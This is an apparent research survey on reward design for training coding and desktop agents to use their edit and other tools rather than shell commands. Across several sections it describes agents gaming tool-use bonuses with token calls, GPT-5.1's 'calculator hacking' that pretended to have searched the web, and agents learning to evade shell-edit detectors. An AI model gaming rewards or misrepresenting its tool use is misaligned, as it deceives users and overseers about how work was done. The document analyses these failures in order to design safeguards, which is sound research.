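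0.5 × (1 + *b*) > 0.7, so *b* > 0.4

In general, if the agent succeeds at rate *t* with the tool and *s* with the shell, the threshold is *s* − *t* for a bonus that doesn't require success and (*s* − *t*)/*t* for one that does. The difference is large when the tool works badly. If the tool succeeded 10% of the time and the shell 70%, the thresholds would be 0.6 and 6. Requiring success therefore makes a bonus much less likely to lead an agent to use a tool that rarely works.

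With the third bonus, tool use tends to stop short of the target. If the target is 50% and *b* is 1, the tool earns more reward than the shell only while 0.5 − *f* is greater than 0.2, so training would raise tool use only to about 30%. If *b* is 0.4 or less, the bonus would never outweigh the shell's advantage.

These thresholds compare average rewards. GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, so a tiny bonus can have a large effect. If all eight rollouts in a group pass the tests and two of them use the edit tool, the outcome reward alone gives every rollout an advantage of zero. Either of the first two bonuses gives the tool rollouts an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, whether the bonus is 0.4 or 0.001. A bonus for any call does the same in groups where every rollout fails, so it can train the agent to call a tool on tasks it can't yet solve. Hu and colleagues discard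 groups in which all the rollouts succeed or all fail, which prevents both effects.

### One token call is enough

An agent can earn any of these bonuses by adding a blank line with the edit tool, as described earlier, and then fixing the bug through the shell. Such a rollout counts as using the tool but succeeds as often as one that uses only the shell. With a bonus of 0.5, which is above both thresholds, the average rewards are:

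| What the agent does | Success rate | Reward with a bonus for any call | Reward with a bonus that requires success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the shell | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Edits with the tool | 50% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Makes one token call, then uses the shell | 70% | 1.20 | 1.05 |

The bonus gives honest tool use a higher reward than the shell alone, but the token call gets a higher reward than either. A larger bonus doesn't help. If the bonus is for any call, honest tool use earns 0.2 less than the token call, whatever the size of the bonus. If the bonus requires success, the difference is 0.2 × (1 + *b*), so it grows with the bonus. The target-based bonus has the same weakness, because it is the same for a token call as for an honest one.

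An agent that does its work with the tool gets more reward than one that calls the tool just to collect the bonus and then works in the shell, but only if the tool succeeds more often than the shell. In that case the outcome reward already favours the tool, and the bonus is useful mainly for getting the agent to try it. If the tool and the shell are equally reliable, both behaviours get the same reward, and the bonus doesn't train the agent to prefer either. These bonuses are therefore easiest to game when a developer most needs them, such as when an edit tool provides a safeguard but is harder to use than `sed`.

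An agent can earn a tool-use bonus by making a token tool call while still doing the main work with raw commands. Training can reinforce this behavior only if it appears in some rollouts, but it can easily appear by accident. For example, if calling any provided tool earns the bonus, an agent that opens `settings.py` with the view tool and edits it with `sed` already earns it.

A developer can detect token calls by tracking the adoption rate and the substitution rate together. If the share of tasks with a call to the edit tool rises from 10% to 100% while the agent still makes 95% of its edits through the shell, the extra calls are mostly token calls. The developer could also base the bonus on the finished work, for example by making it proportional to the share of changed lines that the edit tool wrote, so that the agent would get no bonus for adding a blank line and then deleting it.

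### More tool calls, but no better work

Fan, Li and colleagues tried a bonus on their desktop model, which could click instead of calling a tool. They added 0.1 to the advantage of a step if its tool call met three conditions:

- The call ran without an error.
- The tool was one that can change something, not one that only reads.
- The model had not already made the same call with the same arguments in that rollout.

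The model could earn the bonus even if the rollout failed. The conditions keep it from earning the bonus by repeating one call or reading files it doesn't need, but they don't exclude every pointless call. For example, the model could earn the bonus twice by adding a blank line and then deleting it, because the two edits have different arguments and both change the file.

The researchers added the bonus to individual steps because it had no effect when added to the rollout's total reward. Rescaling that total and spreading it over all the steps shrank the bonus to about 0.0001. On a single step, a bonus of 0.1 outweighs the outcome, which typically contributes only about 0.07. A tool call in a failed rollout might get −0.07 from the outcome and +0.1 from the bonus, so training would encourage the call even though the rollout failed.

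Developers often add a training penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself, and this penalty could also cancel the bonus for using tools. When Fan, Li and colleagues used the original model as the reference, the penalty outweighed the bonus, so they instead used the version that had produced the latest rollouts.

With these choices, training with the bonus on 24 tasks raised the model's adoption rate on spreadsheet tasks from 3% to 33% within 23 steps. The rate still rose from 2% to 29% when the model always picked its most probable next token, so the increase didn't depend on random sampling.

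The model's accuracy did not improve on the 48 tasks that the researchers had kept out of training. No task changed lastingly from failure to success, and accuracy on the seven tasks that involved spreadsheet tools did not change.

This is because many of the calls didn't do what the task required, even though 98% to 100% of them ran without an error. The model made 23 find-and-replace calls that used regular expressions (patterns that describe the text to find) and 16 calls to convert a file format, and none had the intended effect. With only 23 find-and-replace calls, the true success rate for these could be as high as about 12%, but the model was clearly bad at using this tool.

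The software that ran the tools reported success even when a pattern matched nothing. A find-and-replace call that changed nothing could therefore meet all three conditions and earn the bonus. Reporting the number of replacements would have helped the model detect its mistake. If the bonus had required a change to the document, such a call would not have earned it.

Fan, Li and colleagues conclude that the model needed better training data on how to use the tools rather than a better reward. Results from two other methods support this. The researchers trained the model to imitate steps from its better rollouts, and separately added tool documentation to the prompt. Both methods raised tool use substantially, and the documentation tripled the calls it was meant to encourage, but neither improved accuracy.

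The result on new tasks is weaker evidence against the bonus than it appears. Training with only an outcome reward didn't improve accuracy on those tasks either, in any setting the researchers tried, so the training set may have been too small for any improvement to carry over. They also ran each configuration only once. The failed find-and-replace calls are better evidence, because they show directly that the model had learned to call a tool without learning to use it correctly.

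### Rewarding tool use or varied attempts

Kim and colleagues compared a tool bonus, given only when the answer is correct, with a reward for exploring more widely. Their model could zoom in on an image before answering, but it had almost stopped doing so when trained with only an outcome reward. The table compares five ways of training the model.

| Training | Rollouts with zooming, start → end | Accuracy on spatial questions | Accuracy on depth questions |
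|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 20% → 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Outcome reward and tool bonus | 20% → 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Outcome reward and varied exploration | 20% → 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |
| Outcome reward, no zooming allowed | 0% | 58.1% | Not reported |
| Varied exploration, no zooming allowed | 0% | 57.8% | Not reported |

The bonus stopped the collapse, and by the end every rollout zoomed at least once. But accuracy on the spatial questions was only 0.7 points higher than with the outcome reward alone, and accuracy on the depth questions, which the model had not trained on, was 2.2 points lower. The target-based bonus from PixelReasoner produced the same trend.

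To encourage exploration, the researchers rewarded entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. They applied this reward only when average entropy fell below 0.9, and strengthened it as entropy fell further. A reward of fixed strength had been hard to tune because it did nothing when too weak and made the model mix languages or repeat itself when too strong.

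The bonus seems to have failed because the model kept zooming in on the same areas. Partway through training, the researchers sampled 50 rollouts for each training question and measured how much the zoomed areas overlapped, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The model with the bonus zoomed about three times as often as the model with only an outcome reward, but the overlap was almost the same (0.557 and 0.554). The entropy reward lowered the overlap to 0.494. In one example, the question was which of two objects a man was facing. The model with only an outcome reward kept zooming in on the man, while the model with the entropy reward also zoomed in on a stroller that mattered to the answer.

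The entropy reward didn't help when the model could not zoom, so entropy alone didn't produce the gain. This fits the earlier idea that zooming served as scaffolding during training.

The advantage of exploration may be a little smaller than it looks in the table, because the 62.9% is the best score that model reached at any point in training, while the 59.9% for the bonus is a final score. But the ranking was the same with a different agent on questions about medical images, where accuracy was 46.3% with the outcome reward, 47.2% with the bonus and 48.8% with the entropy reward.

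The bonus may have led the model to zoom in sometimes without using the enlarged picture. Researchers could check by replacing each enlarged picture with a blank one and seeing whether the model answers just as well.

If the developer wants better answers, these results favour rewarding exploration. If the agent has to use the tool for another reason, such as letting a person review every edit, rewarding exploration helps little, because it let tool use fall to 3%. A bonus can keep the agent calling the tool, but the developer then has to make sure that the agent does the actual work through those calls.

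### Paying only where a tool helps

Hu and colleagues designed a more selective reward for ToolCUA, a desktop agent that can click or call tools. Its total reward is

*R* = format + accuracy + 0.4 × tool choice + 0.2 × length

The format term rewards correctly written output, and the accuracy term rewards completing the task. The other two terms apply only if the agent completes the task. The tool-choice term is 1 if the agent calls at least one tool on a task where tools help, or calls none on a task where they don't, and 0 otherwise.

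The length term scores a successful rollout by its length relative to others on the same task. A rollout of average length scores 1, shorter ones more and longer ones less. If the average is 15 steps, a 10-step rollout scores 1.33 and a 20-step rollout scores 0.72. The term has a weight of 0.2, so the shorter rollout earns about 0.12 more reward. This favours a tool call that replaces several clicks.

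The tool-choice term needs a label for every task showing whether tools help. To produce the labels, the researchers had a leading AI model attempt each task up to 32 times with tools and up to 32 times without. They labelled each task according to which way clearly succeeded more often, and left out tasks with no clear difference. People then checked the labels.

People checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 91.7% of the 60 that favoured tools and 80.0% of the 40 that didn't. By their judgement, about one in five labels of the second kind would have rewarded the agent for ignoring a useful tool. The labels also reflect what helped a strong model, but ToolCUA is a small one, and the comparisons of coding interfaces showed that a tool that helps one model can hinder another.

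ToolCUA had already learned to use tools before Hu and colleagues trained it with this reward. They started from 10,000 recorded desktop runs, most of which contained only clicks and typing. They had an AI model invent tools that could replace parts of those runs, then checked each invented call against the screenshot that followed the original clicks. They fine-tuned ToolCUA on the resulting examples, which switched between clicks and tool calls, and gave it extra reinforcement learning at the points where it had to choose between the two.

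Two comparisons suggest that both the examples and the reward mattered:

- **Reward without the examples.** The model's accuracy improved, but it made almost no tool calls for most of training. This fits the earlier point that training can't reinforce a tool that the model hardly ever tries.
- **Examples without the tool-choice and length terms.** After 20 training steps, accuracy was about 7 points lower than with the full reward, and tool use went up and down without a clear trend.

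The second comparison removed both terms at once, so it can't show how much the tool-choice term contributed. The length term might account for much of the gain by itself. Reinforcement learning with a length term but no tool-choice term raised the accuracy of a click-only version from 34.9% to 42.1%. With tools and the full reward, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 46.9%. The two gains are similar (7.1 and 8.7 points), although the starting points and available actions differed.

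The finished agent completed 46.8% of tasks with its tools and 42.9% when it could only click, and the tools cut its average run from 19.4 steps to 14.9. On tasks that combined several applications, which the researchers had excluded from this stage of training, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 23.9%. On a set of Windows tasks, adding tools raised accuracy from 37.7% to 40.5%. These gains on unfamiliar tasks, which Fan, Li and colleagues' experiment did not produce, support the idea that a model needs to learn how to use a tool before a reward for using it can help.

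ToolCUA still made little use of its tools. On tasks where a tool would help, it called one in only about a third of its successes. It averaged 0.12 tool calls per failed run, so it used a tool in at most about 22% of all its runs on those tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet used tools in far more of its successes but did worse with tools than without them. An agent can evidently gain from using its tools on a small share of tasks if it chooses those tasks well.

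The tool-choice term also doesn't stop an agent from calling a tool just to collect the reward. On a task labeled "tools help", an agent that makes one useless call and then completes the task by clicking earns the same 0.4 as one that really uses the tools. With an average run of 15 steps, the extra step would lower its reward by only about 0.013 through the length term. ToolCUA averaged 2.11 tool calls in its successes on these tasks, so it didn't usually make just one useless call per run, but the average doesn't show whether its calls were useful.

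### Penalising calls that weren't needed

Chen and colleagues worked on the opposite problem, in which a model calls tools for questions it could answer by reasoning. Their method, Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO), reduces the reward for unnecessary calls, mainly on easy questions.

EAPO measures the difficulty of a question, *d*, as the share of rollouts that answer it wrongly. It then compares the number of tool calls in a rollout, *c*, with the smallest number in any correct rollout, *c*min. The adjusted reward is

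[*d* + (1 − *d*) × e^(−(*c* − *c*min))] × original reward

The method treats a rollout without tools as if it had made *c*min calls, so it never reduces the reward for one. The table shows the reward for a correct answer when at least one correct rollout used no tools:

| Question | Difficulty | No calls | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 14 of 16 rollouts correct | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
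| Hard: 2 of 16 rollouts correct | 0.875 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

On the easy question, two unnecessary calls reduce the model's reward by about three-quarters. On the hard one, they reduce it by about a tenth, so the model can keep experimenting with tools. If every correct rollout had needed one call, *c*min would be 1, and a single call would not lower the reward.

The forced rollouts without tools, described earlier, make this comparison possible. When Chen and colleagues tested the method without the adjusted reward, the model made 3.49 calls per question instead of 1.99 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require searching, and its score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. On maths problems, the number of calls hardly changed (1.06 instead of 1.03), but accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.6%. The penalty therefore removed many searches without making the answers worse.

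As written, the formula has a small loophole that lets extra tool calls reduce the penalty for bad formatting. A rollout with incorrect formatting gets an original reward of −1, which the formula multiplies by the same factor. On the easy question, a badly formatted rollout with five tool calls would get about −0.13 instead of −1. Applying the adjustment only to positive rewards would fix this.

An agent that already avoids its tools would probably avoid them more under EAPO, but a developer could change the formula to count shell edits instead of tool calls, and require a few rollouts in each group to use the edit tool. The agent would then lose reward for shell edits mainly on easy tasks that it had also completed with fewer shell edits. Adding a needless call to the edit tool before running `sed` wouldn't help the agent, because the `sed` command would still count as a shell edit. The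 change would work only if the harness could recognise shell edits reliably. If it missed edits made inside Python scripts, training might teach the agent to use scripts instead of `sed`.

### A browser used as a calculator

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", a behaviour very like a token call, in a deployed OpenAI model. GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do a calculation while acting as if it had searched the web. A count of browser calls would include this as tool use, and a user might wrongly believe the answer came from online sources.

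Williams and colleagues classify the behaviour as a new form of reward hacking, which implies that training rewarded it. A bonus for using the browser would explain it, because using the browser for a calculation would earn the bonus as easily as using it for a search. But training could also have favoured answers that merely looked well researched. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes tests for what appears to be the same behaviour, listed among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". That name suggests another possible incentive, because a calculation has no web sources to cite. The case is good evidence that a deployed model can call a tool for show, but weaker evidence that a tool bonus was the cause.

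GPT-5.4 still showed the behaviour in 35.2 per 100,000 replies, or about one in 2,800. The sample came from ChatGPT conversations and excluded OpenAI's coding agent, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often coding agents make token calls.

OpenAI's researchers looked for a way to catch such behaviour before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used a third model to check the replies for misconduct. In a retrospective test, this method would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released.

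It was much less accurate at predicting how often the behaviour would occur. For GPT-5.4, it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the live product. A developer who wants to know how often an agent makes token calls should therefore test it with the tools and settings it will have in use.

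## Can staged rewards reduce avoidance without inviting reward hacking?

Staged rewards could probably reduce tool avoidance, but an agent can easily game them unless they depend on what a tool changed rather than on the call itself. A staged reward gives credit at successive milestones or changes the weights of its parts as training proceeds. In several experiments, detailed rewards helped models choose tools and fill in their arguments. None of those experiments gave the model a shell as an alternative, so they don't show that a staged reward would stop an agent from using `sed`.

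A developer could stage the timeout agent's reward in four ways:

| Design | What the agent gets | Cheapest way to game it | Check that blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | Separate rewards for a valid call, the right tool, the right effect and the right result | Make a pointless edit with the tool, then fix the bug with `sed` | Pay for the effect only if the edit tool produced it |
| Gated milestones | The same rewards, but each depends on reaching the earlier milestones | Make one real edit with the tool and the rest with `sed` | Scale the reward to the share of changed lines that the tool wrote |
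| Fading bonus | Extra reward for using the edit tool, which shrinks to zero | Make token calls until the bonus ends | Pay by changed lines, and measure shell edits after the bonus ends |
| Shell withheld at first | Only the four provided tools, with bash added later | Write a test that changes the source file, and run it with the test tool | Run tests on a copy of the code and discard any changes they make |

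### Milestones within a task

Milestones help most when the agent rarely succeeds. If every rollout in a group fails, the model learns nothing from an outcome reward, but milestone rewards can still score a rollout that edited the right file above one that never found it.

Suppose the timeout agent gets 0.1 when a provided tool runs without an error, 0.1 for calling the edit tool on a file that needs changing, 0.3 for the right change and 0.5 for passing the tests. As in the earlier example of harder bugs, it succeeds 50% of the time with the edit tool and 70% with the shell. If every successful rollout makes the right change, the average rewards are:

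| What the agent does | Any route counts for the effect | Only the edit tool counts for the effect | Only the edit tool counts, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits with the tool | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Uses the view tool, then `sed` | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Makes a token edit, then uses `sed` | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

If changes made by any route count, the token edit earns the most, as it did with a simple tool bonus. Counting only changes made with the edit tool puts honest tool use slightly ahead. If the tool succeeded 40% of the time instead of 50%, honest use would earn 0.52 and the token edit would again earn the most.

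In *ToolRL*, an early comparison of detailed and all-or-nothing rewards, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 4,000 examples and scored each call a model wrote against a known correct call. For the timeout edit, the correct call has a tool name and three arguments: the path, the old text and the new text. Their formula would give one point for the tool name, one for the set of argument names and one for each correct value, then rescale the total, at most five, to a range from −3 to 3. A call with only the new text wrong would get four points, or 1.8 after rescaling. A bash command would get −3. Under the strictest version they tested, which required an exact match, both would get the lowest score.

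On a general test of tool calling, the detailed reward beat the exact-match reward by 9.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1.6 for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.2 for Llama-3.2-3B. Much of the smallest model's gap appears to come from tool overuse. It correctly declined irrelevant tools in 12.2% of cases with the exact-match reward and 56.4% with the detailed reward. Its accuracy on one set of ordinary calls hardly changed (76.4% and 78.0%).

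These results show that partial credit can teach a model to write a tool call correctly. They leave open whether it would make a model prefer a tool to an equally good alternative, because each example came with a correct call and any other output counted as a mistake.

Milestone rewards also need a limit on how often an agent can collect them. For the student project *Learning When to Use Tools*, Srinivasan trained a tiny neural network, not a language model, on simulated tasks. At each step it could think, use a calculator, look up a fact or answer. One reward scheme added 0.1 for every call to a suitable tool and subtracted 0.01 per step, so each repeated call added a net 0.09. The network learned to make 8.1 calls per task, close to the ten-step limit, compared with 1.3 under an outcome reward. Its accuracy was still 98.0%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed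 the problem. Rewarding each milestone only once per rollout would have removed the incentive to repeat calls.

### Making later rewards depend on earlier ones

Gates make the reward for token calls much smaller. In the last column of the table, the token edit earns 0.20 because it never reaches the effect milestone, and missing that milestone also blocks the reward for passing the tests.

The drawback is that a working `sed` fix now earns 0.10, while a failed attempt with the edit tool earns 0.20, so the reward trains the agent to fail with the tool rather than succeed without it. That could make sense if the company can't accept unreviewed changes. A developer who mainly wants working code would do better to reverse the gate and reward tool use only when the tests pass. Gates also need exceptions for jobs the tool can't reasonably do, such as a replacement across 40 files.

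Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, used gates to train an assistant for investment advisers. Its alternatives to the right tool were mainly other provided tools. The correctness part of the reward multiplies three scores:

correctness = valid tool names × share of required tools called × accuracy of arguments

If any score is zero, the multiplied score is zero. When Liu added the scores instead, the tool error rate was 22% rather than 15%, and the assistant completed 8 percentage points fewer tasks. Liu attributes this to the model learning to make up for choosing the wrong tool by filling in the arguments well. Adding scores would allow this, but the evidence comes from a single author's in-house set of 500 queries, so it needs repeating elsewhere.

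Liu's total reward can also score a useless call as highly as correct work, because it adds up separate rewards for correct formatting, correctness and using few steps. Suppose a task needs one call. An agent that makes one valid but irrelevant call gets 1 for format, 0 for correctness and 1 for efficiency. An agent that does the task correctly in two calls gets 1, 1 and 0, which is the same total. Rewarding efficiency only when the work is correct, as Hu and colleagues did for their desktop agent, would lower the first agent's total to 1.

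### Intermediate rewards that an agent can't farm

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential-based shaping, a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which behaviour earns the most overall. The developer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. A step from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor, which determines how much less later rewards count. At γ = 1, they count in full.

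Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.2 once the timeout agent has found the right line, and 0.6 once the edit tool has changed it correctly. With γ = 1, making the change adds 0.4 to the reward and undoing it subtracts 0.4, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly making and undoing the change. With a smaller γ, a loop of *n* steps that starts and ends at state *s* adds a discounted total of γ^*n*Φ(*s*) − Φ(*s*), which is never positive if the potentials are zero or more. Srinivasan's network could not have gained reward from repeated calls under this scheme, because a second identical call would not have raised the potential.

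The same cancellation happens over a whole rollout. With γ = 1, the extra rewards from the first state *s*₀ to the last state *s*_T add up to

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_T−1)] = Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The developer sets the potential of every finished rollout to zero, which leaves −Φ(*s*₀). All rollouts of one task start in the same state, so they all receive the same total. Here is how that works out for two successful rollouts in the timeout example:

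| Step | With the edit tool | With `sed` |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the line | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Changes the line | +0.4 | 0 |
| Passes the tests and finishes | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 | 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 |

This protects against gaming, but it limits how much shaping can reduce avoidance. If using the shell gives an average reward of 0.7 and using the edit tool gives 0.5, shaping changes both by the same constant, so the shell's reward is still 0.2 higher. Shaping can help an agent discover sooner that a tool is better, but it can't make the tool preferable when using the shell gives more reward.

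Shaping has no effect in standard GRPO, which gives the whole rollout one advantage. Adding the same constant to every reward shifts the mean by that constant and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so every advantage stays the same.

Shaping can therefore help only when training assigns credit step by step. Suppose a step's credit is all the reward from that step onwards. Changing the line then gets 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 with the edit tool and 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 with `sed`. Both equal the final outcome minus the potential before the step. A well-chosen potential still doesn't favour the tool, but it can make learning less noisy, because a success gets less credit if the agent was already likely to succeed.

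Crediting each step only with its immediate reward, 0.4 for the tool and 0 for `sed`, would favour the tool but ignore the 0.6 deducted at the end. The scheme would then be an ordinary bonus with no protection against gaming. The same thing happens if a developer forgets to set the potential to zero in rollouts that run out of turns.

### Scoring each tool call

Another way to give step-by-step credit is to train a second model to judge individual tool calls. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* for agents that answered questions with a search engine or solved maths problems with Python. When these agents didn't use a tool, they reasoned without one.

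The researchers had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, label each call in a set of rollouts for necessity (whether the task needed it) and quality (whether its arguments were good). A call scored 1 only if it passed both tests. They trained a smaller model on these labels, then added its scores to the outcome reward with a small weight. Human reviewers checked 100 of the labelled rollouts and judged the labels 89% accurate on each test.

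Adding the scores to an outcome reward raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points in all eight comparisons. Too much weight on the scores lowered accuracy. For the smaller search agent, accuracy was 32.8% with no call reward, 34.9% with a weight of 0.05 and 30.6% with a weight of 0.3.

The experiments also show how a reward for good calls can cause avoidance. Later calls tended to score lower because mistakes carried over from earlier ones. When the researchers compared each call's score with all the others in the group, the model learned to make fewer calls. They fixed this by comparing first calls only with first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. For example, if first calls in a group average 0.8, third calls average 0.5 and all calls together average 0.7, comparing against all calls would discourage a third call that scores 0.6, even though that is above the average for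 third calls.

With the fix, a search agent made 2.72 calls per question instead of 2.36. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 42.5% with the fix and 41.2% without it. The uncorrected method could reduce tool use more in a coding agent with a shell, because that agent could stop calling the edit tool and make all its edits through the shell.

Rewarding only the quality of calls or only their necessity was slightly worse than training without any call reward. With quality alone, the search agent made 3.96 calls per question, compared with 2.75 when calls also had to be necessary, and accuracy fell to 31.1%. With necessity alone, accuracy was 32.3%. The necessity test should catch the timeout agent adding a blank line and then deleting it, because the fix doesn't need either edit.

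Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, judged the whole sequence of calls instead. They trained a model only to plan searches and calculations, and gave the results to a separate model that wrote the answer. A language model judged whether the calls had gathered everything the question required. A badly formatted rollout scored −1, and repeated or faulty calls lost reward.

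On questions with known answers, their 8B planner led to the right answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for a model trained on a judge's ratings of its final answers. The completeness of its tool use improved by more, but training had rewarded completeness, so the gain in correct answers is better evidence. On 925 rollouts, the judge's completeness reward agreed with human labels only 74.6% of the time, and its answer reward only 65.3%.

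A reward for completeness probably wouldn't reduce avoidance in the running example, because an agent that searches with `grep`, edits with `sed` and runs `pytest` has done everything the task requires. The judge would also have to consider which tools the agent used.

### When does a fading bonus have a lasting effect?

A fading bonus rewards the agent for practising with the edit tool, then shrinks to zero. As explained earlier, for the agent to prefer the tool, a bonus that doesn't depend on success must be at least *s* − *t*, the success rate with the shell minus the success rate with the tool. Once the bonus is gone, that preference can survive further training only if *t* ≥ *s*, that is, if practice has made the agent at least as successful with the tool as with the shell. Otherwise, a bonus of at least *s* − *t* has to remain.

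Suppose the shell succeeds 70% of the time throughout training. The bonus starts at 0.4, and the agent really does edit with the tool. The table shows two possible outcomes:

| Stage of training | Bonus | Tool reward if practice helps a lot (success rate) | Tool reward if practice helps a little (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.90 (50%) | 0.90 (50%) |
| Halfway | 0.20 | 0.82 (62%) | 0.73 (53%) |
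| Three-quarters | 0.10 | 0.78 (68%) | 0.64 (54%) |
| End | 0 | 0.72 (72%) | 0.55 (55%) |

If practice helps a lot, using the tool earns more than the shell's 0.70 throughout. If it helps only a little, using the shell starts to earn more before the bonus ends, and training begins to undo the agent's habit of using the tool. A developer who stops training early might not notice, because the agent could still be using the tool at that point.

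Earlier experiments suggest that an agent could either keep using a tool or stop once the training support is removed. Ye and colleagues' search agent kept searching after the examples disappeared from its prompts, probably because searching helped it answer questions. Fan, Li and colleagues' desktop agent learned to call its find-and-replace tool but not to use it correctly, so it would have had little reason to keep calling the tool without its bonus.

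Token calls are especially damaging here, because they earn the bonus without giving the agent any practice at real edits.

The bonus's effect may also fade less gradually than the bonus itself. GRPO divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, so when every rollout in a group succeeds, a tiny bonus has the same effect as a large one. In those groups, the pressure to use the tool would stay constant until the bonus reached zero, then vanish. Leaving out this division, as Sutawika and colleagues did, would let the pressure fade with the bonus.

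Qian and colleagues compared gradual and abrupt changes, though they varied the weight on correct formatting rather than a bonus for choosing a tool. The gradual schedule started with equal weights on format and correctness, then slowly moved towards correctness. The abrupt schedule made a similar change after 30 steps. The table gives accuracy on their general test of tool calling:

| Weights during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
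|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, more weight on correctness | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Fixed, equal maximum for both | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Abrupt change | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| Gradual change | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |

The gradual schedule beat the abrupt one for all three models, but it was only slightly better than fixed weights for two of them and slightly worse for the third. The gradual and abrupt schedules also ended with different weights, so the speed of the change may not explain all of the difference between their results.

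Staging a reward can't fix it if it rewards the wrong behavior. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 46.2% to 33.2% when it was rewarded for longer reasoning, and to 28.5% when the target length was raised gradually instead.

### Withholding the shell, then restoring it

A developer can also get the agent to practise using its tools without adding a bonus to the reward. The timeout agent would start training with only its search, view, edit and run-tests tools. It would have to use them for every successful fix, so training would no longer depend on the agent trying the edit tool by chance. Later, the developer would give the agent bash in a growing share of rollouts. Mixing rollouts with and without bash in the same group would allow a direct comparison during training, much as Chen and colleagues did when they forced some rollouts to run without tools.

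The early tasks have to be solvable without a shell, so they can't include bugs that require installing a package. An agent that habitually uses the shell may also keep calling bash after it is removed, just as the smallest model in Fan, Zhang and colleagues' experiment kept calling its missing tools.

Once the agent has the shell back, its habit of using the edit tool can last only if the tool works at least as often as `sed`. The same is true when a bonus for using the tool fades.

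A student experiment tested the gradual withdrawal of a calculator rather than a shell. It trained a very small language model to solve arithmetic puzzles under three conditions: with the calculator always available, with access declining to zero over the first two-thirds of training, and with no calculator.

| Calculator during reinforcement learning | Accuracy without the calculator | Accuracy with the calculator |
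|---|---|---|
| Always available | 3.6% | 54.3% |
| Gradually withdrawn | 36.8% | 48.8% |
| Never available | 36.8% | 48.4% |

The model that always had the calculator performed far worse without it, and still tried to call it in about two-thirds of its attempts. Withdrawing the calculator gradually prevented this, which is a reason not to remove a familiar shell all at once.

The right-hand column suggests that a coding agent trained without the shell might return to bash as soon as it could. Even the model that had no calculator during reinforcement learning scored about 12 points higher when given one. It had learned to call the calculator during earlier fine-tuning, and the test prompt included two examples of how to do so. However, the experiment had only one training run per condition and 50 test puzzles, so the collapse is the only clear result. In the study of models that can crop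 and zoom, by contrast, Qwen2.5-VL called its tool much less after training without it.

### Safeguards against gaming

The most useful safeguard is to reward what the edit tool changed. After each rollout, the harness could take a clean copy of the code, replay only the edit-tool calls and compare the result with the agent's final files. If the agent made the fix with `sed`, the timeout would still be 30 after the replay. If it used the edit tool only to add and delete a blank line, the replay would also show no useful change. The agent could still work out the fix with `sed`, undo it and enter it again through the edit tool. That would waste steps, but the change would go through the tool's checks and appear in its log. Some rollouts in which the agent used the tool properly would fail the replay, for example because a formatter had changed the text between two edits, so a person should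 inspect a sample of the failures.

Training should also include tasks where no provided tool helps, or where the shell is clearly better. For example, the timeout agent could be asked a question it can answer from the prompt, or asked to make replacements across many files. The reward for these tasks should depend only on the result. Qian and colleagues included examples where the model should reply without a tool, but the effect varied by model. After training with the detailed reward, Qwen2.5-3B correctly declined irrelevant tools in 84.9% of cases, up from 56.0%, while Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 82.5% to 56.4%. Developers should therefore test for tool overuse after training, even if the training data included such tasks.

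Finally, the developer should keep some tasks, traces and graders out of training, because a rising training reward isn't enough evidence of improvement. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, models first fine-tuned on examples earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning than models that weren't, but scored lower on the tests afterwards. If one language model scores calls during training, a different model and a few people should grade the held-out traces.

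The same applies to the shell-edit detector, since training may teach the agent to make edits the detector misses. As a separate check, people should read a random sample of traces. If the detector reports fewer shell edits but the readers find as many as before, the agent has learned to evade the detector.
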